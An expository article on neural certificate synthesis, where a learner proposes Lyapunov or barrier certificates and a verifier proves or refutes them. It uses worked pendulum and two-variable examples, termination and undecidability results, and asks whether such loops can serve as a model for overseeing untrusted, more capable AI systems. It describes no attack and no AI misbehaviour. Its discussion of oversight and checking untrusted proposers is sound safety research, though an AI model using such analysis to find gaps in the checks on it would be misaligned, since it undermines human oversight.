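# Learner and verifier loops as a model for overseeing learned systems

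## Certificates, learned controllers and the problem of oversight

Oversight of an AI system means that people judge and correct what it does, both during training and in use. This is manageable when the overseers could have done the work themselves. For example, a senior programmer can find the mistakes in a junior colleague's code. Oversight gets harder when a system produces work its overseers could not have produced, or more than they can read. In software, the volume alone is now a problem. Ammann (2026), in the programme thesis of Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the British funding agency ARIA, writes that AI agents produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that people's ability to verify it has not kept pace. Ammann expects the same gap to open soon in parts of science, engineering and decision making.

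Engineers usually judge a system they cannot fully understand by testing it, but a test covers only the case tried. An autopilot that behaves well from ten thousand starting positions may still fail from another, and because positions and speeds vary continuously, no number of tests can cover them all. Engineers can often fill the gaps by reasoning about the design if somebody designed the system by hand, but they have much less to reason with when the system is a trained neural network. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) treats AI components inside larger machines as black boxes, known only by their outputs for particular inputs.

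Neural certificate synthesis, a method from control engineering and computer science, can prove that some properties of some systems hold in every case. A neural network proposes a certificate, a mathematical object whose properties imply that a system is safe or stable. A separate program then either proves that the certificate is valid or returns a case in which it fails, and the network trains on that case and tries again. Several researchers now propose this loop as a general pattern for trustworthy AI. A certificate simple enough to check by hand helps show why.

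### A pendulum that comes to rest

Take a weight on a rigid rod, swinging from a pivot with some friction. Two numbers settle everything about its future: the angle θ between the rod and the downward vertical, and the speed ω at which that angle changes. Together they make up the *state*. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the state changes. If we choose units so that the constants for mass, length, gravity and friction all equal one, the rule is short:

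- θ changes at the rate ω
- ω changes at the rate −sin θ − ω

The term −sin θ is gravity pulling the weight back down, and −ω is friction. Following the rule forward from one starting state gives a *trajectory*. These trajectories have no neat formula, and a computer can only approximate them one at a time.

The proof that the pendulum ends up hanging still uses its energy, E = ½ω² + (1 − cos θ), where the first term comes from motion and the second from height. The energy is zero when the pendulum hangs at rest and positive otherwise. Its rate of change is ω(−sin θ − ω) + ω sin θ, and the gravity terms cancel to leave −ω². This shows, without solving the equations of motion, that the energy never rises and that it falls whenever the pendulum is moving.

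At the top of each swing the pendulum stops for an instant, so ω is zero and the energy momentarily stops falling, even though the pendulum is away from its resting position. One can argue that this doesn't matter, because gravity moves the weight on at once, or one can modify the function. Let V = E + ½ω sin θ. Completing the square shows that V is also zero at rest and positive elsewhere, and a line of calculus shows that its rate of change is at most −½(ω² + ω sin θ + sin² θ). That quantity is negative unless ω and sin θ are both zero, which happens only when the pendulum hangs straight down or balances exactly upright. V equals 2 when the pendulum is balanced upright. A pendulum that starts below the upright position with V under 2 therefore can never climb to it, and V must keep falling until the weight hangs still. This short argument covers all of the infinitely many such starts.

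V is a *Lyapunov function*, a certificate of stability. It is lowest at the resting state and falls along every trajectory. Abate suggests thinking of a Lyapunov function as a kind of energy store, and V is nearly a literal one.

Safety requires a different kind of certificate. Suppose the pendulum's weight must never touch a shelf at the height of the pivot. The pendulum needs an energy of at least 1 to get that high, and its energy never rises, so if it starts with less than 1, it never reaches the shelf. The level E = 1 separates the states the pendulum can reach from the unsafe states. A function with such a level is called a *barrier function*, and it is a certificate of safety. Plain energy falls just short of being a Lyapunov function in the strict sense, but it works as a barrier function without modification.

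With a motor at the pivot, the pendulum can be balanced upright. The rule that turns the current state into an action, here a twist of the motor, is the *controller*. Physical energy is no longer much help, because the motor can add energy as well as remove it. If the controller is a neural network with thousands of weights, a suitable function may well exist, but it isn't a standard textbook quantity, so somebody has to find it. Abate notes that control engineers have usually built Lyapunov functions by hand from the physics of each system. A *neural certificate* is a neural network trained to serve as the certificate. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* describes researchers training the controller and the certificate together in many cases.

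### Learner, verifier and the two kinds of failure

Abate calls the whole construction "neural proofs" and divides it into two parts. A *proof rule* is a general statement that if a function with certain properties exists, then the system meets its *specification*, the formal statement of what it is supposed to do. The *certificate* is a function that has those properties for a given system. For the pendulum, the proof rule is Lyapunov's theorem and the certificate is V. Mathematicians can prove a rule once, but each system needs its own certificate, and Abate sees finding it as the practical difficulty.

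Under most proof rules, a valid certificate proves that a system has a property, but failing to find one does not prove that the system lacks it. A system may be stable even if the functions searched did not include a valid certificate. Several rules can also prove the same property, some with stricter conditions than others.

The search has two components. The *learner* proposes candidate certificates, and often the controller too. The *verifier* accepts a candidate, refutes it, or reports that it could not decide. When it refutes a candidate, it returns a *counterexample*, a state in which the candidate breaks one of its conditions. In the pendulum proof, the state θ = 0.5, ω = 0 was a counterexample to energy as a strict Lyapunov function, and the extra term in V repairs the failure there and at every other turning point. In neural certificate work the verifier is often an SMT solver,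 a program that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula containing arithmetic. Engineers give it the formula for a violation ("a state other than rest at which V does not fall"). If the solver establishes that no values satisfy the formula, it has proved that no violation exists anywhere in the region. A *formal verifier* is one whose acceptance amounts to such a proof.

In slides hosted by SoS-VO, an online network for security research, Sicun Gao, a computer scientist who helped to start this line of research, writes the task as ∃V ∃g ∀x Φ(V, g, x). This means that there is a certificate V and a controller g such that the conditions Φ hold for every state x. The learner proposes V and g, and may guess them by any method, even a bad one. The verifier checks that the conditions hold for every x, and the guarantee depends on that check.

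A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a candidate that breaks the stated conditions. A method is *complete* if it finds or accepts a valid certificate whenever one exists. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier can be sound but useless by rejecting every candidate, or complete by accepting every one. Neural certificate methods require soundness but mostly lack completeness, which Abate lists among the subjects of continuing theoretical work. An accepted certificate is therefore strong evidence that the conditions hold, which matters more for safety, but even a long failed search is only weak evidence that no valid certificate exists.

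### From Lyapunov to neural networks

The proof rule is the oldest part of this loop. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published a method for proving that a system is stable without solving its equations of motion. Computer scientists later developed a similar method to prove that programs stop. A *ranking function* assigns each state of a program a number that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. For example, Euclid's procedure for finding the greatest common divisor repeatedly replaces a pair of numbers with the smaller one and the remainder after division. The remainder shrinks each time and cannot go below zero, so the procedure ends. Alan Turing gave an argument of this kind for a program in 1949.

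Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie proposed barrier functions much later, in 2004, for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with abrupt switching. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) still cites their paper. In systems with randomness, such as a drone in gusty wind, no function can be guaranteed to fall at every step, so researchers use *supermartingale certificates*, functions whose expected value does not rise from one step to the next.

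The loop comes from another field, the automatic writing of programs. In 2006 Armando Solar-Lezama and four colleagues, including Sanjit Seshia, published a method called *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, or CEGIS, in which a programmer writes a program with holes and a computer fills them. The computer first finds a filling that works on a few inputs. A checker then looks for an input on which the completed program fails, and that input is added to the set for the next attempt. The method does not require the unknown to be a program, and engineers later used it to find certificates.

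Researchers began using neural networks as certificates in earnest around 2019, when Gao and two colleagues presented Neural Lyapunov Control at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. Thomas Henzinger, a computer scientist at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, describes the meeting of the two fields as something of an accident in *From Formal Methods for Continuous Systems to the Safety of Neural Network Controllers* (Henzinger, 2023). In his account, specialists in verification had spent decades working with certificates that are functions on continuous spaces, and "entirely independently" the neural network became the favoured way to represent such functions. Older algebraic methods of computing certificates typically look for polynomials, whereas a network can take many more shapes, which helps when the controller is itself a network.

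Abate acknowledges that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier seems odd, but says that it "surprisingly works" on many different problems. His group released FOSSIL, a software tool for this method, in 2021 and extended it in 2024 to produce controllers as well. Other groups have built their own tools. The University of Waterloo's *Who watches the AI watchman?* (2025) describes networks trained to satisfy stability proofs and a logic-based system that checks them, and gives power grids and autonomous vehicles as examples of intended uses. The learner does not have to be a network trained for the purpose. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), large language models propose the certificates, and SMT solvers and Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, verify them.

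### Certificates for AI in general

The most prominent statement of the wider ambition is *Certificates in AI: Learn but Verify* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026), an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the main professional society for computing. Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia propose what they call certifiable machine learning, in which an AI system supplies each result with a certificate that others can check before relying on the result. The three come from the traditions just described. Clark Barrett of Stanford builds SMT solvers, Henzinger works on neural certificates, and Seshia co-authored the 2006 paper.

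Under the proposal, people require a learned system to supply evidence for each result, and they trust only the checker of that evidence. They don't have to establish that the system itself is reliable, which nobody knows how to do in general. Algorithm designers have done this with ordinary software for years. Suppose an untrusted program reports that the greatest common divisor of 21 and 15 is 3. It can also output the equation 3 = 3 × 15 − 2 × 21. Anyone can confirm that 3 divides both numbers, and the equation shows that every common divisor must also divide 3, so none can be larger. This check works however the program found its answer, even if the program is buggy, hostile or a neural network.

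The definition limits the method to problems where somebody can write down conditions that a checker can test and that imply what people care about. This is easy for the divisor and the pendulum. For a legal brief or a piece of medical advice, no proof rule exists yet, and nobody knows what function would serve as V. In the 2023 abstract, Henzinger accordingly claimed formal guarantees only for "an important class of AI systems such as robots and autopilots", which have states and dynamics. In *Neural certificates*, Giacobbe (2025) extends the method to model checking, the exhaustive verification of hardware and software designs, arguing that checking a certificate is much simpler than finding one. People already write formal specifications for these designs too.

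Other researchers are more ambitious. Ammann's programme aims to expand the speed, scale and scope of mathematical modelling and formal verification far beyond what is now possible, with AI doing much of the work. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark reports results on "vericoding", where a human writes only the specification and an AI system writes the program and the proof that it complies. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark expected these rates to rise quickly. The results are good evidence that AI systems can satisfy formal specifications, but they do not show how much of what people want from AI can be specified.

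Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic takes up this problem in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He is broadly in favour of using AI to write verified software but denies that it can substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. He argues that explicit software will not outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so people will still use learned systems for some tasks. This seems a sound objection to replacing neural networks with conventional programs. It has less force against neural certificates, where the controller remains a network and only the argument about it is formal. But it applies again wherever the learned system does something for which nobody can write the conditions, which includes most of what a general-purpose assistant does. Even some advocates of formal methods agree. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, a forum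 post by one such advocate, dismisses the idea of capturing good behaviour in a specification and proving an AI system "correct" as the "strawiest" of straw men.

Few people therefore expect a Lyapunov function for a chatbot. The more serious claim is about the loop's structure, in which a weaker but reliable checker tests the work of a powerful, untrusted proposer, the checker's objections drive the proposer to improve, and people end up relying on work they could not have done. Many plans for overseeing advanced AI have this structure but use a less exact verifier: a human reviewer, an AI system that grades another's answers, a debate between two AI systems before a judge, or a red team, meaning people or programs that attack a system to find its failures. None of these produces a proof. Control engineers have also begun to relax the requirement for one. Abate describes work with Luke Rickard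 and Kostas Margellos that drops the SMT solver to handle larger systems and instead offers a statistical guarantee based on samples. The open questions are which features of the original loop made the verifier's approval valuable, and how many of them remain when the verifier is no longer formal.

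## How the loop finds a certificate

The loop is small enough to run by hand on a system with two variables, x and y:

- x changes at the rate −x + 4y
- y changes at the rate −y

From any starting point, y decays to zero, followed by x, so the system settles at the origin. These equations have a simple solution that shows this, but the exercise is to prove it without the solution, as engineers must do with harder systems.

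### A search by hand

Suppose the learner may propose only functions of the form V = x² + c·y², with c a positive number. Every one of them is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, so half of what a Lyapunov function needs comes free. The other half is that V must fall along every trajectory. Its rate of change works out as

V′ = −2x² + 8xy − 2cy²

and the verifier has to decide whether this is negative at every state except the origin.

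The first candidate has c = 1, which makes V the squared distance from the origin. At the state (1, 1), V′ = −2 + 8 − 2 = 4, so V is rising there and the candidate fails. For any c, V′ at (1, 1) is 6 − 2c, which is negative only if c is above 3, so this counterexample also rules out every other candidate with c equal to 3 or less.

The learner now tries c = 3.5. This passes at (1, 1) but fails at (2, 1), where V′ = −8 + 16 − 7 = 1. For any c, V′ at (2, 1) is 8 − 2c, so c has to be above 4.

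With c = 5 the verifier finds no counterexample, and a little algebra explains why:

V′ = −2x² + 8xy − 10y² = −2(x − 2y)² − 2y²

This is minus a sum of two squares. It is negative unless both squares are zero, which happens only at the origin, so V is a Lyapunov function and the system is stable. The learner used the states (1, 1) and (2, 1) to arrive at c = 5, but the proof does not depend on them.

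### Good and bad counterexamples

At c = 3.5, the verifier could have returned any state with y = 1 and x between about 1.29 and 2.71, since all of these are counterexamples. For example, (1.3, 1), where V′ is 0.02, refutes the candidate just as (2, 1) does, but it only forces c above 3.51.

In general, the state (s, 1) forces c above 4 − (s − 2)². The state with s = 2 therefore gives the full requirement, c > 4, in one step, while any other state gives a weaker bound. If the learner raises c just past each bound, and the verifier keeps returning states where the proposal barely fails, progress is slow. The bounds might be 3.5, 3.75, 3.875 and so on, each halving the distance to 4 without reaching it. They could also converge to a value well below 4. Both components are working correctly in such a run, since every proposal satisfies all the earlier counterexamples and every counterexample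 is genuine.

One remedy is for the verifier to look for severe violations instead of returning the first one it finds. *Hyperlyve* (2026) describes a verifier whose training loop searches near each counterexample for the worst violation. In the example, holding y at 1 and moving x in the direction that raises V′ leads from (1.3, 1) to (2, 1).

The learner can also take larger steps by searching only values of c up to 4.5 and always proposing the midpoint of those not yet ruled out. In the worst case, each counterexample rules out only the value just tried and those below it. The learner then proposes 2.25, 3.375, 3.94 and 4.22, and the last is valid.

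### From one number to a network

A neural certificate has many adjustable weights in place of the single number c, and the learner cannot solve for them directly. Instead, it turns the Lyapunov conditions into a *loss*, a number that measures how badly a candidate violates them, and reduces this loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020; first presented at NeurIPS in 2019) calls its loss the Lyapunov risk. At each sampled state, the loss adds max(0, −V), which penalizes negative values of V, and max(0, V′), which penalizes increases in V. It averages these sums over the samples and adds the square of V at the origin, where V should be zero.

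In the hand-worked example, with (1, 1) and (2, 1) as the samples, this loss is 5 at c = 1 and 0.5 at c = 3.5. Raising c lowers the loss, so gradient descent moves c in the right direction. But the loss reaches zero at c = 4, where V′ at (2, 1) is zero rather than negative, so a candidate can have zero loss and still narrowly fail on its own training data.

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, dealt with this by asking for a margin. Their loss penalises any sampled state at which V′ is above −0.01 or V is below 0.01. It also gives a small reward for going beyond the margin, so training does not stop at the edge. They demonstrated the whole loop on a system in which x changes at the rate −x + xy and y at the rate −y, within a circle of radius 100 around the origin. The network had two hidden units, each of which squares its input, so that

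V = (w₁x + w₂y)² + (w₃x + w₄y)²

The learner drew random states from the circle and adjusted the four weights until V met the conditions at all of them. The verifier then fixed the weights, treated x and y as the unknowns, and gave the negated conditions to an SMT solver as two separate queries. The solver searched the circle, excluding the origin, for a state where V′ ≥ 0 in one query and a state where V ≤ 0 in the other. It found a counterexample to each of the first two candidates, and the learner retrained with each one before the third candidate passed.

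Abate and colleagues added each counterexample to the training set along with 20 random points from its neighbourhood. They found that a learner given only one or two new points tends to fit those points and little else, which leads to the same creeping search, with long runs of counterexamples lying close together. The extra points help the learner learn more from each counterexample with little extra computation. They need not be counterexamples themselves, and they cannot weaken the guarantee, because the solver checks the final candidate from scratch.

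The running times give some idea of what was practical in 2020:

- On this two-variable system, a network with two units took 0.06 seconds for a circle of radius 10. At radius 500 it ran out of time, while a network with 50 units took 12 seconds and one with 200 units took just over six minutes.
- Networks with two hidden layers all ran out of time at radius 200 and above.
- Two systems with three variables, both at radius 1,000, took 0.3 and 33 seconds. In the slower case the solver accounted for nearly all of the time.

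The 50-unit network's success is surprising because a single layer of squaring units always produces a quadratic function of x and y, so 50 units can express no more here than two can. The extra units must have made a valid certificate easier for gradient descent to reach. How long the loop takes, and whether it succeeds, can depend as much on such incidental details of training as on the system under study.

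### Training the controller as well

Abate and colleagues took the system as given, while Chang and colleagues trained a controller and its certificate together. To see what this adds, suppose the 4 in the first equation of the hand example is a controller setting, k. At (1, 1), V′ is then −2 + 2k − 2c. The learner can repair the failure of c = 1 by raising c above 3, as before, or by leaving c alone and lowering k below 2. With c = 1, any k between 0 and 2 also passes at every other state. A counterexample to the pair may mean that the certificate is wrong for a good controller, or that the controller is bad. The loss does not distinguish these cases, and gradient descent adjusts both the controller and the certificate.

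Chang and colleagues say that older algebraic methods could not search for an explicit controller and a certificate at once, because the unknowns of one multiply the unknowns of the other. Gradient descent can search for both together, but the controller needs a sensible starting point. Training from a random controller rarely went well, so they began with a standard linear controller designed for small deviations from the target state. The certificate's weights could start at any values.

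When Chang and colleagues applied the loop to balancing a single pendulum, training took about 26 seconds and the solver's check took less than one. A model of a hovering aircraft with six state variables took 24 minutes to train and 51 seconds to check, and a two-link robot with four variables took 100 minutes to train and nearly eight minutes to check. For these last two, they slightly relaxed the conditions after training had converged, to avoid numerical problems in the solver. The proofs for those systems therefore establish slightly weaker conditions than the textbook ones.

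A proof over a bounded region also may not guarantee that every trajectory starting there will settle. V falls everywhere in the region, but a trajectory could leave before it settles, and the proof does not cover what happens outside. The guarantee holds for starts inside a *level set*, the states at which V is below some value, if the whole set fits within the region. Engineers call such a set a region of attraction. The basic loss does not favor larger regions of attraction, so Chang and colleagues added a term that does. They report regions 300% to 600% larger than those of the linear controllers they started from.

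FOSSIL, the Oxford group's tool, made the method available to people who had not built it. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) gives an example in which the user writes an eleven-line file specifying the equations, the region (a disc of radius 1), the kind of certificate, the number of sampled states (1,000), the network (five squaring units) and the solver. The first version of the tool handled only stability and safety, while the second also handles combinations, such as reaching a target while avoiding an unsafe region and then staying near it for good.

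When FOSSIL 2.0 trains a controller, it adds a loss term that does not depend on the certificate. This term is smaller the more directly the controller moves the state toward the origin. The resulting certificate applies to the specific controller that will run, whereas a control Lyapunov function proves only that a suitable action exists at each state, and another program must find that action.

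### What each outcome establishes

A round of the loop can end in several ways, and only one of them supports a conclusion about the system.

| Outcome | What it establishes | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | The candidate meets the conditions at every state in the region | The loop stops with a certificate |
| Refuted | This candidate fails at the state returned | The learner retrains with that state |
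| Undecided | Nothing yet: the solver gave up, or found a state too close to the borderline to call | The learner retrains anyway, or engineers tighten the solver's tolerance |
| Out of time | This search did not succeed within its limits | Engineers change the network, the region or the limits |

Refuting a candidate certificate does not show that the system is unstable. In the hand example, every value of c up to 4 fails, yet the system is stable. With c = 1, the counterexample (1, 1) shows only that the state moves away from the origin for a while, with x rising from 1 to about 1.9 before it decays, so squared distance is a poor measure of progress. Showing that a system is unstable or unsafe requires different evidence, such as a trajectory that enters the forbidden region.

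A round can end undecided because the solver works to a limited numerical precision. Chang and colleagues used dReal, an SMT solver with a chosen numerical tolerance. If dReal reports that no violation exists, that is a proof, but a state it reports as a violation may only be within the tolerance of violating the conditions. In the hand example with c = 4.001, the candidate is valid, but V′ at (2, 1) is −0.002, so a solver with a tolerance of 0.01 may return (2, 1) as a violation.

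Chang and colleagues point out that such spurious counterexamples cannot lead to a false proof, since they only become extra training points. They are right about soundness, but the learner may abandon a valid candidate and keep searching. *Hyperlyve* lists as advantages that its verifier returns no false counterexamples and ends the loop as soon as a valid candidate appears. Abate and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping everything polynomial, because their solver, Z3, can in principle decide any question about polynomials exactly.

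Chang and colleagues made another compromise near the origin, where V and V′ both approach zero and rounding errors can swamp them. They left a small ball around the origin out of the check. For the pendulum, the ball had a radius of 0.2, inside a region of radius 6. They regard disturbances that small as physically insignificant. Abate and colleagues regard the result as a weaker kind of stability, and checked their own candidates all the way to the origin. The difference may well not matter for a robot, but it affects whether a certificate exists at all.

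### Whether the search must end

Abate and colleagues set a limit of 100 rounds and stated that they could not guarantee termination. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, studied whether loops that learn programs terminate. If there are finitely many candidates, the loop ends, because each counterexample eliminates at least the candidate it refutes. If c had been restricted to whole numbers from 1 to 10, the learner could have failed at most four times. There is no such guarantee with infinitely many candidates, as is the case when c or the weights of a network can vary continuously.

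Jha and Seshia also showed that a learner whose verifier always returns the smallest counterexample can learn exactly the same classes of programs as a learner that gets arbitrary ones. This is compatible with the creeping search because "smallest" refers to the size of the input, which has little to do with how many candidates the input eliminates. The theorem also concerns what a well-chosen learner can eventually learn, not how quickly. The creeping search required both a cautious learner and a verifier whose counterexamples eliminated few candidates, and the midpoint rule fixed it by changing only the learner.

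The loop can learn less when the verifier reports only small counterexamples. Suppose the correct program accepts every number above 500, and the learner proposes one that accepts every number above 300. The proposed program wrongly accepts the numbers from 301 to 500. If the verifier never reports mistakes on numbers above 100, it won't report any of these, and the learner will keep the wrong program no matter how many rounds the loop runs.

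The number of counterexamples a finite search needs depends on the candidates. Jha and Seshia relate this number to the *teaching dimension*, the number of examples an ideal teacher would need to single out the hardest target in the class. When exactly one candidate is correct, no learner and verifier loop can guarantee finishing with fewer examples. In the hand example, an ideal teacher would need only the state (2, 1) to eliminate every bad value of c. In the worst classes, the teaching dimension is only one less than the number of candidates, so even the best counterexamples eliminate candidates almost one at a time. Finding the smallest sufficient set of examples is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

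Some searches over infinitely many candidates are guaranteed to terminate. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) compares eight lines of work, and five of them, including its own, provably terminate. FOSSIL and the method of Chang and colleagues lack this guarantee.

The methods that terminate typically restrict the candidates to sums of fixed terms with adjustable coefficients, like x² + c·y². Each state then imposes a linear condition on the coefficients, so a counterexample rules out every candidate on one side of a flat boundary. The learner can extend the midpoint rule to many dimensions by proposing a point near the centre of the remaining space, so that each counterexample removes a good share of it. Within a number of rounds that can be calculated beforehand, the learner either finds a certificate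 or shows that any valid coefficients fill a region smaller than a chosen size.

That second answer is more informative than a timeout, but it applies only to the candidates, not to the system. It is not available when the candidates are neural networks, because the weights in successive layers multiply one another. A counterexample then no longer makes a flat cut, and gradient descent may settle on weights that fail the existing samples even though better ones exist. Engineers who choose a network get a much richer set of candidates but lose the guarantee that the search will end. For small systems, the richer set is sometimes not worth losing that guarantee. Hsieh and colleagues certified systems with two and three variables using a few thousand samples and a bound on how sharply the dynamics can vary, without access to the equations.

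### Whether there is anything to find

Even a good learner fails if none of the candidates it can search is valid. By the converse Lyapunov theorems, every system that settles in the required sense has a smooth Lyapunov function. But the theorems do not supply that function, and it may not be among the candidates, because any learner searches only a small part of the set of smooth functions.

Some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function that works over the whole plane, and Chang and colleagues cited such results as a reason to use neural networks. Abate and colleagues demonstrated their method on one of these systems. Their squaring network is itself a polynomial, and it succeeded because it only had to work inside a circle.

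Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, found a system for which a smaller circle does not help. It has two variables, and every term in its equations has degree three. It is easiest to describe by the distance r from the origin and the angle θ around it:

- r changes at the rate r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ)
- θ changes at the rate r²

The state circles the origin, moving outwards in some directions and inwards in others. Over a full turn the cosine averages to zero and the −1 remains, so the state spirals inwards overall. The function H = r²·exp(−5 sin 2θ) adjusts the squared distance r² for direction, and its rate of change is −2r²H. H is a valid Lyapunov function, but it is not a polynomial.

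No polynomial works because none can cancel enough of the 5 cos 2θ. To do so, the rate at which the candidate's logarithm changes with the angle, divided by the candidate's degree, would need a strong component that repeats twice per turn. Liu and Fitzsimmons measure that component by a coefficient. The system contributes 5/2, and the condition that V never rises allows at most 1 to remain, so the polynomial would have to cancel at least 3/2, but the coefficient for a polynomial of any degree is below 1. The main result, which they checked in Lean, disproves a conjecture that every stable system of this homogeneous type has a polynomial Lyapunov function.

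Their theorem also excludes every real-analytic function, meaning any function that agrees with its own power series around each point, on any neighbourhood of the origin. Networks of squaring units compute polynomials, and the tanh networks of Chang and colleagues compute analytic functions, so neither kind, at any size, can certify this system all the way to the origin. Leaving out the small ball around the origin removes the obstacle, because on the remaining ring a polynomial can match H and its slopes as closely as anyone likes. Chang and colleagues introduced the ball to avoid rounding errors, but for a system like this one their method can succeed only with it.

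In 1976 the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold asked whether any algorithm could decide the stability of polynomial systems, and he later conjectured that none could. Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved the conjecture for the basic notion of stability, under which trajectories that start close enough to the resting state remain close. The proof translates a computer program into a polynomial system that is stable exactly when the program halts. No algorithm can decide in general whether programs halt, so none can decide stability in general, even for systems with only five variables.

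A month later Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, extended this to systems that must also settle at the origin from every starting point. They describe a search that finds a certificate for every stable system of this type. It looks for a polynomial divided by a power of the distance from the origin, trying higher and higher powers. An earlier theorem guarantees that a stable system has a certificate of that form, and Alfred Tarski's algorithm decides whether one exists for each power. The search is sound and complete but far too slow for practical use.

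The search runs forever on an unstable system, and no formula can specify in advance how long engineers should wait before concluding that a system is unstable. Such a formula, combined with the search, would decide stability, which is impossible. With a longer time limit the search finds more certificates, but a timeout still doesn't prove that a system is unstable. For polynomial systems whose terms differ in degree, it remains an open question whether any search can be guaranteed to succeed on all the stable ones.

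## When checking is easier than finding

When the loop does find a certificate, engineers have good reason to rely on a result they might never have reached themselves. The hope for AI oversight is that people can do the same much more widely. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can state the property they want.
2. When a system or an answer has that property, a certificate exists that shows it.
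3. The learner can produce that certificate.
4. Checking the certificate is cheap, and the check is sound.
5. People can therefore rely on a result they could not have found.

Supporters argue mainly that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, listed "Evaluation is easier than generation" among his grounds for optimism in the 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He called it a very general principle that also holds for alignment research. Jason Wei, another AI researcher, claims more modestly in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. Whether verification is easy for some tasks or in general affects how much work people can safely delegate to AI. The forum essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes to the alignment researcher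 Paul Christiano the view that verifying solutions is generally easy, and reasons that if this is right, people can safely delegate to AI in some deep and general sense. The essay does not share that view, and traces a huge difference in worldview to this one disagreement.

The other premises can fail too. People can state exactly what it means for a pendulum to settle, but *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, by Namjoshi and Zuck, lists as an open question how to certify a learned model whose task has an imprecise or incomplete specification. Another premise is that a certificate exists. The converse theorems guarantee a Lyapunov function for every stable system, but Liu and Fitzsimmons found a stable system with no polynomial Lyapunov function. Outside mathematics there are no converse theorems, so a good answer may have no certificate.

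### Solved puzzles and universal claims

Wei's first example of easy verification is sudoku. Solving a puzzle can take a long time, but checking a finished grid only requires looking at its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Finding a solution establishes that some grid g satisfies the rules, or ∃g Φ(g), while checking only requires calculating Φ(g) for the given grid.

Finding a certificate means showing that some function V meets the conditions at every state x, or ∃V ∀x Φ(V, x). Checking fixes V and leaves ∀x Φ(V, x), which is still a claim about infinitely many states. The verifier therefore also has to search, looking for a state that breaks the conditions. This search is smaller than the learner's because V is fixed, but the verifier can't go through the states one by one, as it could with the columns of a sudoku.

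In the hand-worked example, rewriting V's rate of change as minus a sum of two squares proved that V falls everywhere except at the origin. Trying states one at a time would never have shown this. The rewritten form is in effect a second certificate, showing that V has the property claimed for it. Somebody had to find that form, but anyone can check it by multiplying out the brackets.

An overseer who doubts the verifier can also check a rejection more easily than an acceptance. To confirm a rejection, they put the counterexample into the formula and do one calculation. An acceptance means that a search found nothing, so they must either trust the solver or ask for a proof. Namjoshi and Zuck describe the same imbalance for logical formulas whose variables are true or false. A set of values that makes the formula true is short and quick to check. A proof that no such values exist is also easy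 to check step by step, but there is no guarantee it will be reasonably short.

This weakens a popular argument from complexity theory. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve, which would make checking easier than finding for those problems. But quick checking is part of the definition of NP, so the class isn't evidence that checking is quick in general. Proving that a certificate has no counterexample is typically a problem in coNP, where the short proofs are for "no" answers.

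For some tasks, finding is easier than checking. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Supporters reasonably reply that an overseer rarely has to judge an arbitrary program and can refuse any program that comes without a proof that it halts. The learner then has to look for programs it can prove will halt. Neural certificate synthesis works this way when the learner also designs the controller, because the learner can abandon a controller that works but is hard to verify and train one that is easier to certify. The reply is less helpful when the overseer must judge whether a particular existing system is safe.

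### How hard the check can be

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, each of which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Verifying such a network usually means asking whether any input in a given region produces an output in a given forbidden region. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver for these networks, describes verifying even simple properties of them as NP-complete, meaning that the problem is in NP and at least as hard as any other problem in NP. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) note in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that the NP-complete problem is finding a violation, and that proving there is none is coNP-hard.

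The difficulty comes from the units' two modes. If we fix which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to linear equations, and a computer can quickly check whether any input fits them. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this fact to show that the problem is in NP. But n units have 2ⁿ patterns of on and off. The networks in *Reluplex*, intended for use aboard aircraft, have 300 units and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Simplifying a network does not help much unless it removes the ReLUs entirely. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) shows that verifying a network whose units pass every number through unchanged is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. Froese and colleagues prove that with ReLUs, verification stays hard even for networks with just two layers and a single output.

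Polynomial certificates can also be hard to check. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, recall that deciding whether a polynomial of degree four is ever negative is NP-hard. *NP-hardness of Deciding Convexity of Quartic Polynomials and Related Problems* (2010) traces this result to earlier work on matrices by Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi. If the equations of motion contain cubic terms, even a quadratic V generally has a rate of change of degree four, so the verifier faces a problem of this kind. Finding a certificate is no easier, since Ahmadi and Parrilo prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a cubic system has a quadratic Lyapunov function, or whether it is stable at all.

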